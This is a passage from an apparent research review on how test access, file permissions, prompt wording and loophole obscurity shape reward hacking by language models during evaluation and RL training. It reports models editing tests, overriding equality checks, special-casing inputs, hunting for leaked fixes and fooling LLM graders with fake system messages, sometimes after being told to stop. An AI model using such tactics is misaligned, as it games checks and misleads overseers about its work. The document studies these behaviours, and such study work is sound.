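The models probably hadn't forgotten the hack, since they had used it throughout training and had seen o4-mini's examples before that. The passage therefore seems to have done more than inform them. Although it didn't explicitly allow hacking, the models may have treated it as permission, or simply as a sign that this was the kind of task where one overrides the test. Or they may have learned to follow the instructions in front of them and been unable to easily produce the hack without them. Asking the trained models to look for exploits, without describing any, would help distinguish these explanations. A high hack rate under that prompt would mean that they could still produce the hack without a description, and that the passage had mainly affected their inclination to use it.

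To separate the effects of information and permission in general, a researcher would have to vary both at once. They could, for example, give the same model no description, a subtle hint or a full description, combine each with a request, a neutral sentence or a prohibition, and run each of the nine combinations several times. The Institute came closest, but it varied the style of hint on the larger Olmo and the permission on the smaller one. We therefore can't tell from its results whether a prohibition matters less when the hint is vague, or whether detailed English would still have worked best if the prompt had encouraged hacking.

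## How do test access, file permissions and file placement change the hack rate?

An experimenter can also change what the model can reach without changing the prompt. In a coding task with a test file in the working folder, hiding the file keeps the model from reading or altering the expected answers. Making the file read-only keeps the model from rewriting a test, but the model can still write code that returns the expected values for just the inputs in the file. If the exploit is a file of answers, the experimenter can leave it readable but put it somewhere harder to find.

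These controls affect different parts of the hack rate. Hiding the tests pushes P(notice) towards zero. Making them read-only doesn't change P(notice), but it sets P(succeed given try) to zero for hacks that edit the tests. Moving an answer file deeper or surrounding it with decoys lowers P(notice) by making the search longer. Encrypting the file also lowers P(succeed given try) by making the hack harder to carry out.

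"Read-only" can mean two things. The operating system can refuse the edit, so the model immediately sees an error and knows it can't make the change. Or the scorer can let the model edit its copy, then restore the original before running the tests, so the model learns that the edit didn't work only from a failing score, if at all.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) provides the most direct evidence on test access. For this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests of existing coding problems so that the tests contradicted the written specification. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds a second that requires a different output for the same input. A correct solution fails both versions,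 so every pass is a cheat and the pass rate is the cheating rate.

They built two sets of tasks, each in both versions, from 103 hard programming puzzles in the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 repairs to real software projects in SWE-bench. For the repairs, they ran each altered test on the code with the known correct fix and on the unfixed code, and discarded the test if either passed. They tested eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5), three Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. Each model could submit up to ten times and was shown which tests had failed. The standard prompt told the model not to modify the tests, and to stop if it found a flawed one.

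With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repairs and o3 on 49%. Newer models seem to cheat less than these 2025 ones. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) ran the conflicting repairs in a somewhat different set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each cheated in 28–30% of runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 18%.

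Zhong and colleagues then compared three access conditions on the repairs:

| Condition | Cheating | Honest performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | High, as above | Normal |
| Read-only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Largely restored compared with hidden tests |
| Hidden | Near zero | Worse |

Hiding the tests lowers the hack rate because a model without access to the false expected value is unlikely to produce it. The few remaining passes mostly came from code general enough to handle unexpected tests, so they may not have been deliberate cheating. But honest performance also fell, because hiding the tests removes legitimate information. Bug reports often leave out details that the tests specify, such as the exact wording of an error message.

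The effect of read-only tests depends on how a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

- editing the tests
- changing how comparison works, for example with the always-equal object
- keeping a hidden record, such as a count of how often a function has run, so that the same input can give different outputs
- special-casing, which means recognising the test's inputs and returning the value it wants

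Only the first method needs permission to write to the test file. On the conflicting repairs, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder used that method in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix, with each method accounting for more than 14% of their cheats.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let h be the cheating rate with full access, m the share of cheats that edit the tests, and d the share of blocked editors who manage to cheat some other way. With read-only tests, the rate becomes

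h × (1 − m + m × d).

Opus 4.1's hack rate (h) is 50%, and editing accounts for about 80% of its cheats (m). If editing is blocked and no blocked run finds another method, the rate falls to 10%. It falls to 30% if half of them do, and stays at 50% if all of them do. For GPT-5, editing accounts for at most 58% of cheats, because each of the other three methods accounts for at least 14%. GPT-5's rate would therefore fall from 54% to only about 23% even if no blocked run switched methods. These numbers are approximate because the shares combine two set-ups. Read-only access worked particularly well on Opus 4.1, so the share of its blocked runs that found another method (d) was probably fairly low.

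Some of the fall may be an artefact of broken test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out 66 of 348 conflicting repair tasks and 54 of 348 one-off repair tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. The original quality check would have missed these, since a broken file fails both the correct fix and an empty one. A model with write access can repair the file and pass, which counts as cheating, but a model without it usually can't pass at all. Read-only access therefore removes some "cheats" that were repairs to broken files.

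Models with access to the tests also rarely cheat when they have a reasonable alternative. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard puzzles in a folder where they could read and edit everything, including the tests. On the 145 clearly specified puzzles, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never. In only one of these 435 runs did an agent modify the tests to make them easier to pass. On the other nine puzzles, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the puzzle's own rules, and Codex hardcoded answers to four, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Nine puzzles is a small sample, but the difference is large. ImpossibleBench's tasks resemble those nine puzzles, so its hack rates probably overstate how often models with the same access would cheat on ordinary tasks.

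### Changing the wording while the tests stay visible

Zhong and colleagues also tried four wordings of the prompt on the conflicting puzzles. Each prompt included the tests, so the contradiction was equally visible under every wording. All four also included an instruction in capitals not to modify the tests.

| Wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| A | Follow the specification and pass all the tests |
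| B | Follow the specification |
| C | Follow the specification, point out flawed tests, and put correctness ahead of passing them |
| D | Follow the specification, stop at a flawed test and explain the flaw, and don't shape the code to pass it |

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles under A and B. Under D, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The wording made no statistically significant difference to how well models solved the original puzzles, so D didn't simply make them worse at programming.

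The change was in P(try given notice), since it was too large for discoverability to explain. It was much smaller for o3 than for GPT-5. Wording A also gives the model two instructions that it cannot follow together, since no correct solution passes all the tests. Some of the "cheating" under A may therefore be a choice about which instruction takes priority. That explanation is weaker for B, which doesn't ask the model to pass the tests, yet the rates under B were still above 85%.

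The models had no file-editing tools in this set-up, so most of these cheats were probably code written to satisfy both contradictory checks. The tests were in effect read-only, yet GPT-5's cheating rate still reached 92% under loose wording. Restricting file permissions therefore does not guarantee a low hack rate.

Wording mattered less on the software repairs. A looser prompt, similar to B, raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Two other changes also left the exploit just as visible. Letting models submit repeatedly, with feedback, raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting repairs from 33% to 38%, presumably because some models turned to cheating after honest attempts failed. Letting them end the task by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but lowered Opus 4.1's much less.

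In *Shortcutting the Fix*, NVIDIA researchers Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested access and wording in the same experiment. They gave three open models 300 repair tasks in nine programming languages, three times each. The shortcut, which the researchers hadn't planted, was to get the project's real fix by downloading it, finding it on the machine or recalling it from training. The researchers either left the network on or cut it off, and either used a standard prompt or added an instruction to work out the solution independently. The same three models then judged every transcript, including their own, by voting on whether the run contained an attempted shortcut and whether the shortcut had helped.

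| Model | Runs with an attempt, network on | Runs with an attempt, network off | Share of those runs that succeeded, on → off | Runs with an attempt, network on, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.7% | 58.7% | 72% → 43% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 84.7% | 83.3% | 84% → 29% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 90.1% | 91.0% | 88% → 37% | 13.8% |

Cutting network access left the rate of hack attempts almost unchanged but made attempts succeed much less often. Adding the instruction while leaving the network on cut attempts by more than three quarters. The model judges agreed with human reviewers on about 88% of attempts and 82% of successes in the transcripts that both examined, so the exact figures are uncertain, but errors of that size wouldn't reverse the pattern. An experimenter who wants a model that tries to hack and fails should therefore restrict access, while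 one who wants a model that doesn't try should change the wording.

### Six places to put an answer file

Hack-Verifiable TextArena, which Roth and colleagues released in May 2026, varies how hard the exploit is to find while keeping the task the same. It uses a collection of text games and places a program called a wrapper between the model and the game. The wrapper passes ordinary moves to the game. It also offers the model file commands, such as listing a folder, reading a file and decrypting one, and answers them from a mock filesystem that contains harmless and planted files. File commands don't use up game turns.

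Because every action goes through the wrapper, a fixed rule can detect the hack. For the hidden-solution exploit, the rule checks whether each action reads the planted answer, and a run counts as a hack if any action does. This doesn't require interpreting the model's reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether opening a file should count as hacking.

The planted answer can sit at any of six levels.

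| Level | Where the answer is | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the home folder, with its location stated in the system prompt | Open it |
| 1 | In the home folder, among decoy files | List the folder and pick out the file |
| 2 | One folder further down | Look inside a subfolder as well |
| 3 | Two folders down, with decoys at every level | Search through both layers |
| 4 | In a denser filesystem, with more decoy folders and files | Search through much more material |
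| 5 | As dense as level 4, but encrypted, with the key in a separate folder | Find the file and the key, then decrypt |

Roth and colleagues tested the levels on Wordle, where the player guesses a secret five-letter word. They made the hidden answer the only available exploit and ran five models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6) 30 times each at every level, for 900 runs in total. Hack rates fell with each higher level for the three models they plotted. They left Qwen and Kimi out of the plot because both hacked in every run at level 0 and in none at higher levels.

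The file was in the home folder at both level 0 and level 1, where a single command would have listed it, so its location doesn't explain why Qwen and Kimi stopped hacking at level 1. The prompt mentioned the file at level 0, but at level 1 the models had to find it themselves. Most likely they didn't look, or weren't looking for the answer when they did. Alternatively, they may have taken the mention at level 0 as permission to use the file. In that case, moving from level 0 to level 1 removes permission as well as information, which is the same problem that hints have.

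Both models can find a file. In a wider set of 11 games, mostly at level 2, Qwen read the planted answer in 12% of runs and Kimi in 1.8%. Those runs used different games and lasted three games each, which gave the models more time to explore. Models also hacked more when the games were harder. The zero hack rates in Wordle are also uncertain, since a model with a true rate of 9% would still produce no hacks in 30 runs about 6% of the time.

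### Why the level number is a poor measure

The six levels are in a sensible order, but the step from 0 to 1 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. The steps also differ in what they change. The first removes a hint, the next two add depth, the fourth adds clutter, and the last adds a second search and a decoding task.

Treating the level as an ordinary number can therefore give badly wrong results. In this game, Qwen's hack rate was 100% at level 0 and 0% at levels 1 to 5. The best-fitting straight line starts at 52%, falls by about 14 percentage points per level, and predicts a hack rate of 38% at level 1 and −19% at level 5. Plotting a later outcome, such as misalignment, against the level number would likewise spread a single change in hack rate over five equal steps.

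For the other three models, the scale has more than two useful settings, but 30 runs per level are too few to measure the hack rate at each one precisely. When the true rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a modest difference between neighbouring levels could easily be chance. The steady fall in the hack rate across all six levels is better evidence than the difference between any two neighbouring levels.

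It would be safer to treat the levels as ordered categories and to pilot them on the model in question before choosing which to use. For Qwen, the useful settings would lie between levels 0 and 1. For instance, the prompt could mention the folder but not the file, or state the location with the decoys added. Changing one thing at a time would also show whether the hint or the decoys caused the drop.

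A file's placement can also matter less once a model remembers earlier attempts, because a deeply buried file is hard to find only the first time if the next one is in the same place. Roth and colleagues had three of the models play ten Wordle games in a row with their memory intact. The models often needed several games to discover the hack, but a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Gemini, for example, decrypted a file in one game and set out to repeat the approach in the next.

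### When one route closes

Restricting access can also change which hack a model uses. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* describes several models making this kind of switch. GPT-5 faced a test that required one error code to equal two different strings. It wrote a correct solution, recognised the contradiction, said it would not modify the tests, and submitted honest work that scored zero. After five failed submissions, it wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string, and passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced a test that required two different outputs from the same input. It reasoned that since it couldn't change the test, it would have to change the code, and added a counter so that the second call returned a different value.

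In both cases the model obeyed the literal ban on editing tests and ignored the instruction to stop. These are selected examples, so they show that substitution happens but not how often. They also involve a prohibition in the prompt rather than a locked file.

A model may also rule out one route on its own. In one of Roth and colleagues' Wordle games, Gemini noticed a bug that would reveal the secret word if it entered too short a guess. It decided that using the bug would break the rules, then began investigating where the program stored the word. If the experimenter had planted only the bug, Gemini would have looked honest in this run.

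The NVIDIA experiment suggests that substitution varies between models. On a second benchmark, DeepSWE, removing network access reduced the share of runs with a successful shortcut from 6.2% to zero for GLM and from 7.4% to zero for Qwen, but DeepSeek's share rose from 17.4% to 24.0%. Ludwig and colleagues describe agents falling back on local files and on code remembered from training, neither of which needs a network. The share of runs in which DeepSeek solved the task with the help of a shortcut stayed at 7.7%, so the substitutes may have been less useful.

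Blocking one way to cheat doesn't always lead models to try another. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents machine learning tasks with two possible cheats: altering the code that computes the score and reading the test data during training. They first used scripted attacks that tried both cheats every time. Locking the scoring code or denying access to the test data stopped only the corresponding cheat, and the two locks together stopped both. This confirms that the locks work, but it doesn't show whether a model would switch cheats when one is blocked, because a script can't choose between them.

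Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents based on TinyLlama and a Qwen model without telling them to cheat. The agents tried to tamper with the scoring code in half of the episodes and never tried to read the test data. Locking the scoring code cut successful cheating to zero, and the agents showed no sign of switching to the test data. These models are weak by current standards, though, and may not have been able to find a way to read it. Each total also combines equal numbers of runs from two kinds of agent, so one kind could have tampered every time and the other never.

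Stronger models seem to keep looking for a fix even after it has been removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard repair tasks in a read-only environment, with no network access and the real fixes removed from the projects' history. Nearly every model still searched for the fix on some tasks. The searches tended to start in the project's history, move to its underlying storage when that failed, and then spread to the rest of the disk. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which had one flagged search that Gui regards as ordinary engineering. The environment was designed so that no hack could succeed, so a hack rate based on success would have been zero for both Opus 4.8 and the models that searched everywhere.

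Gui believes that the models learned to search like this in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but Liang and colleagues show that earlier experience with file permissions can affect how often models cheat later. They gave Claude models ten maintenance jobs in which the code was correct and read-only but an outdated test was wrong, so the right fix was to update the test. The models kept notes on these jobs and later received those notes while working on ImpossibleBench's conflicting repairs. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's barely changed, from 18% to 19%.

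Across the five models tested, the share of all runs that cheated by editing tests doubled from 18% to 36%. Test editing also rose from 67% to 83% of cheating runs, which implies that cheating by other methods fell from about 9% to about 7% of all runs. Nearly all the extra cheating therefore used the method the models had learned under the earlier permissions. An experiment that locks the code in one stage and opens the tests in the next could accidentally produce the same shift. Recording the method of each hack, as well as the total, would reveal it.

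## How does the obscurity of a loophole change whether and when training finds it?

A model that gets one attempt at a task will usually miss a well-hidden loophole. Training gives it tens of thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever scores well, so a loophole the model first finds once in 10,000 rollouts can later appear in nearly all of them. Obscurity therefore affects whether the model finds the loophole and when hacking becomes common, but it often has little effect on the final hack rate.

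### The arithmetic of discovery

Suppose each rollout contains a working hack with probability p, and each training step uses 256 rollouts. By the same formula as for 16 attempts at one problem, the chance that a step contains at least one hack is

1 − (1 − p)^256.

Over 300 steps, the model makes 76,800 attempts, and that number replaces 256 in the formula.

| Chance of a hack per rollout | At least one hack in a step | At least one hack in 300 steps |
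|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.026% | 7.4% |

A model will almost certainly produce the hack in the top row at some point during training, and will probably never produce the one in the bottom row. An experimenter would struggle to tell the two apart beforehand, because even the top-row hack would be absent from about 90% of pilots of 1,000 rollouts.

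The middle row has another problem. If an experimenter repeated the same training run many times, about half of the runs would contain the hack. If all of those runs went on to hack constantly, the average hack rate would be about 50%, although no single run would have a rate near 50%.

These numbers assume that p stays fixed and is the same for every problem. But p drifts as the model learns other things, and the hack may be far more likely on a few problems than on the rest. One rewarded rollout also changes the model only slightly, so the model can produce a hack once without learning it.

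### From one hack to nearly all of them

Many of these experiments train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the algorithms that reinforce above-average attempts at a problem. It gives every rollout an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that rollout, or away from it if the number is negative:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

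*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, a successful rollout has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), where s is the share of the group that succeeded. If one rollout in a group of 16 hacks successfully and the rest fail, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1 for each successful hack if eight hack successfully and the rest fail. Training therefore reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer, which is why it can pick up a behaviour that the model almost never shows.

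*F-GRPO* (2026) points out that if all 16 rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This happens when no rollout succeeds and when all of them do. The hack rate can therefore stay near zero for a long time, rise quickly, and then level off near 100%.

Mroueh also proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO, the success rate settles above its starting value, provided that value isn't zero. "Success" here means anything that earns the reward, whether honest or not, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a hack will spread if honest solutions are competing with it. To spread, the hack has to earn more than the group's average reward.

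A simple model shows what this growth does to differences between settings. Suppose that every training step multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.1.

| Hack rate at the start | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 54% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 11% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 58% | 99.4% |

The hack rates in the four settings are very different at step 50 and almost identical at step 150. If the experimenter added a fifth setting so obscure that the model never produced the hack, its hack rate would stay at zero throughout. Training would then end in only two outcomes, even though the settings vary finely in obscurity.

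Real training is less regular, but Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found a similar pattern. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. Separate runs rewarded words that the untrained model used at different rates.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
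|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, and that rare ones just take longer. The experiment didn't test hacks rare enough to show this. Even "Tuesday", which appears in 0.16% of stories, turns up about once every five steps with 128 rollouts per step, so it was easy for training to find. A one-in-a-million hack would be a much harder test.

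The lowest frequencies are also imprecise. They match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, and if the company measured them that way, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The broad trend is clear, but the order of the three rarest words could be partly luck.

In related runs that rewarded the word "silver", its frequency typically rose from near zero to about a half in roughly 20 steps. The reward for the word varied most within groups when about half of the rollouts contained it, as one would expect from the advantage formula.

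### Hints that take work to use

The hints that slowed hacking in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* varied in difficulty. The prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B the answer to each maths problem either directly or as an expression that took one, two or three steps to work out, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12.

With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of calculation delayed this further, but all four versions ended with a reward close to 1.0. Stopping training early would therefore show a clear effect of complexity on reward, which would almost disappear with longer training even though the models with simpler hints had probably hacked many more times by then.

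The comparison measures hacking only indirectly because it uses reward, which honest solutions can also earn. The calculation also affects carrying out the hack, not just finding it. The extra work did show in the reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning could catch the hacks that used the more complicated hints, but missed those that used the direct one.

### Predicting which loophole training will find

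If an experimenter knows how often a model produces each hack and how often the grader accepts it, they can estimate which hack will become common first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using language models as graders. These graders compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the correct answer, and some accept obvious nonsense. The researchers studied 14 families of such nonsense, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, an unsupported claim that the answer is correct, and a fake system message telling the grader to approve the answer.

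For each family, they calculated a score called exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect per training step:

exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate.

Propensity is how often the model produces that kind of answer before reinforcement learning. The false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it, measured on 471 problems. This is close to the formula for the hack rate, except that propensity replaces the terms for noticing and trying. The model can produce a lone bracket without understanding why it works.

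The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced these answers naturally. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses, about 1 in 9,000, fell into any of the families. The researchers therefore took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced some with nonsense, and finetuned it on the resulting set. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They randomly split the families into three groups and rotated the doses across three versions of the model, so every family received each dose once.

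Then they ran 33 training runs with these models. Twenty-four combined four judges, three versions of the model, and either a hard or an easy set of problems. The other nine used three further judges and only the hard problems. Each run lasted 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step. For comparison, three more runs started from a model whose finetuning contained no nonsense.

Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. For each family, the researchers counted the wrong answers that the judge accepted. If a family's share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests, they recorded an exploitation event and took the first test as its onset.

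Twelve of the 33 runs had an event, and in all 12 the family with the highest exposure took off first. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have correctly predicted which family took off first in only six of those 12 runs, and propensity alone in two. No family with an exposure below 1.92 had an event in any of the 33 runs.

Higher exposure also brought earlier onset. The fitted relationship is roughly

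onset step = 280 / exposure,

so an exposure of 2 implies onset at about step 140, and an exposure of 4 at about step 70. This makes sense if hacking takes off after a certain number of rewarded examples. The families that took off had collected between 234 and 804 of them by then.

An untreated model produced far fewer hacks. When Lyu and colleagues trained it against a judge known to be easy to fool, only five of its 76,800 responses belonged to any of the hack families. Neither this run nor the three comparison runs had an event. A hack can therefore appear during training, as the arithmetic of discovery predicts, and still be too rare for training to amplify. The model's natural exposure was below 0.03. If the fitted line extended that far, it would imply onset after roughly 10,000 steps, but nobody has tested whether the line holds there.

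#### Did the assigned dose matter?

Because the doses were rotated, the researchers could test whether planting more examples of a family made it more likely to take off. They scored each event 1, 2 or 3 if its family had received the low, middle or high dose, respectively. Nine events occurred in the 24 runs with the original four judges, seven in high-dose families and two in middle-dose families, for a total score of 25. The researchers then held the events fixed and calculated the total for every possible assignment of families to dose groups. These totals averaged 18.1, and the p-value for the observed total was 0.056.

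This alone is suggestive but not strong evidence. The test was also weak, because all nine events came from only four families. Even the largest total the design allowed, 26, would have given a p-value of 0.017.

Six later runs strengthen the case. The researchers planted only two families at a time, making up 3% to 3.8% of the finetuning examples. They chose pairs where one family had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate, and recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the family with the higher exposure took off first. For example, unsupported claims of correctness took off before fake system messages, even though the model produced them less often, because the judge accepted them three times as often. All six onsets came earlier than the central prediction, so exposure seems to predict which family takes off first better than it predicts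 when.

In three of the six runs, the other family later replaced the one that took off first. Once one family fills most of a group, the group's average reward rises to match that family's acceptance rate, and only a family that the judge accepts more often can gain further. An obscure loophole can therefore overtake an obvious one if the judge accepts it more reliably and the model still produces it sometimes. An experimenter who measures only the final model could easily get the order of discovery wrong.

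#### Hard problems and easy problems

All the events in the 33 runs happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven of eight, even families with exposures up to 9.4 stayed flat.

The formula for advantage may explain this. Early in training, the easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and about 64% of responses to easy ones. A successful hack therefore had an advantage of about 2 on a hard problem (√(0.8/0.2)) and about 0.75 on an easy one (√(0.36/0.64)). The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

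Making the honest task easy doesn't always protect against hacking. In Prime Intellect's runs that rewarded the word "silver", the model learned to include the word fastest when the stated task was almost impossible, but it also learned fairly quickly when it already had full marks for that task. The difference from Lyu and colleagues' result probably comes from how the hack was rewarded. Their model could get full marks with either a correct answer or a hack, so it had nothing to gain by hacking when it could solve the problem. Prime Intellect added the reward for the word to the reward for the task, so even a perfect response could score higher by including the word.

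### When the loophole is a judge's taste

A model cannot find some loopholes by reading or exploring its surroundings. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge an artificial preference and watched how long Qwen3-4B took to exploit it. One judge scored each response for quality, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature. The model saw neither the bonus rule nor the separate scores.

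The team tested four features: particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm tone with friendly closing phrases, and praise for the response itself. They tested each one on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. They counted hacking as having started once the bonus had noticeably inflated rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common onset and the range.

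| Dataset and feature | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct, tone | none | – | – |
| HealthBench, format | none | – | – |

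The same bonus led to hacking as early as step 68, as late as step 478, or not at all. Wang and colleagues suspect the last two features were too rare in their datasets for the model to find in time.

They explain the other differences by how strongly each feature was associated with good responses. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of finding the feature in good responses with the odds in poor ones, over the first 60 steps. If 10% of good responses and 17% of poor ones praised themselves, the ratio would be about 0.5. Training for quality would then tend to suppress self-praise, and the bonus would have to overcome that. It would not tend to suppress a feature with a ratio near or above 1, and may even spread it along with the good responses.

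This explanation is plausible, and the onsets line up with the ratios within each dataset. But it rests on six runs, and a feature that started out more common could spread sooner regardless of its ratio. The researchers also varied the size of the bonus for two of the runs and say that the relationship held throughout, but their numbers don't clearly support this. Format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio than words on HealthBench, yet hacking began much later (step 316 compared with 133 at a bonus of 0.3, and step 262 compared with 70 at a bonus of 1.0). The difference in datasets may account for the mismatch, but the odds ratio isn't enough to predict onset by itself.

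The format runs also show that a hack can be slow to spread after the model has found it. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. During training, the share of responses with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. This slow growth is why the onset for format has such a wide range. On HealthBench, however, a larger bonus made the hack that used particular words appear earlier, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3.

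### Why the starting hack rate doesn't fix the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the most extensive data on timing, from 325 training runs with more than 19 million rollouts. Most runs used 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function or mention that the model can replace it. If the model writes its own function with that name, the grader runs the model's version and accepts a pass. The model receives 0.5 points for code that compiles and another 3 for passing either the real tests or its own.

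This loophole is obscure but not completely hidden. The prompt includes the function's name, but the model has to think of defining it. A model might also write a test function out of habit and receive the reward by accident, which would give training something to reinforce.

Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if the model's own tests pass but its solution fails the real ones. They also count rollouts whose tests are clearly too weak, even if the solution is correct, so their hack rate includes some attempts that would have earned full marks anyway. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of rollouts are hacks.

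A smaller set of 20 runs used a different loophole. The prompt asked for the most minimal code and said it should pass the examples shown, so the model could earn full marks by memorising those examples.

One might expect a model that hacks more before training to reach onset sooner, but this wasn't always the case. Some models with a higher starting rate took considerably longer. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different times, depending on several choices that have nothing to do with the loophole:

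- **The order of the problems.** Training on easy problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions are available to compete with the hacks.
- **The number of rollouts per problem.** More rollouts can bring onset forward. With a hack that appears once in 10,000 rollouts, raising the total from 256 to 1,024 per step increases the chance of seeing it in any one step from 2.5% to 9.7%.
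- **The learning rate.** This sets how far the model moves in response to each batch, so the same rewarded hacks can have a larger or smaller effect.

Chance also affects when training finds a loophole. The researchers ran each of eight recipes, or combinations of training choices, ten times. When they repeatedly split the ten runs into two sets of five, the median onsets of the two sets differed by 23.5% on average. For the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last, the difference was 44.5%. A single run per setting could therefore easily make a more obscure loophole look easier to find than a less obscure one.

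These findings can be reconciled with those of Lyu and colleagues, whose exposure score is essentially the starting hack rate multiplied by the number of rollouts. The score worked best for ranking loopholes that competed in the same run, where they shared the same problems, learning rate and random variation. It worked less well across sets of problems, since hacking did not grow in high-exposure families on the easy sets. The starting rate seems to be a good guide to which loophole a run will find first, but a much weaker guide to whether one run will reach onset before another.

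#### Simulating the onset

To predict onset without carrying out the full training run, Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the probability that the model will solve it correctly, hack it, or do something else. At each step, the simulator draws some imaginary rollouts from these probabilities, compares their rewards as GRPO would, and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the update is

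S(next) ∝ α × S(now) + β.

S(now) and S(next) are the probabilities before and after the step, and ∝ means the simulator rescales the results to add up to 1. Both α and β depend on which rollouts the simulator has just drawn. α strengthens or weakens whatever the model already tends to do on a problem, while β adds new tendencies, including on problems that weren't in the batch. The working version applies a similar update to changes in log-odds and smooths it from step to step.

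β matters for obscurity because it allows a hack to spread from one problem to another. When the researchers looked for the problems that spread hacking most in the runs with visible examples, the top one was a grid-colouring puzzle for which the model had simply hardcoded the example answers. Such blatant hardcoding was rare at first, but it eventually took over. A loophole may therefore be hard to find on most problems and still spread quickly because one or two problems make it obvious. An average discoverability across the whole set would miss this.

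The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for each of the eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs of the same recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

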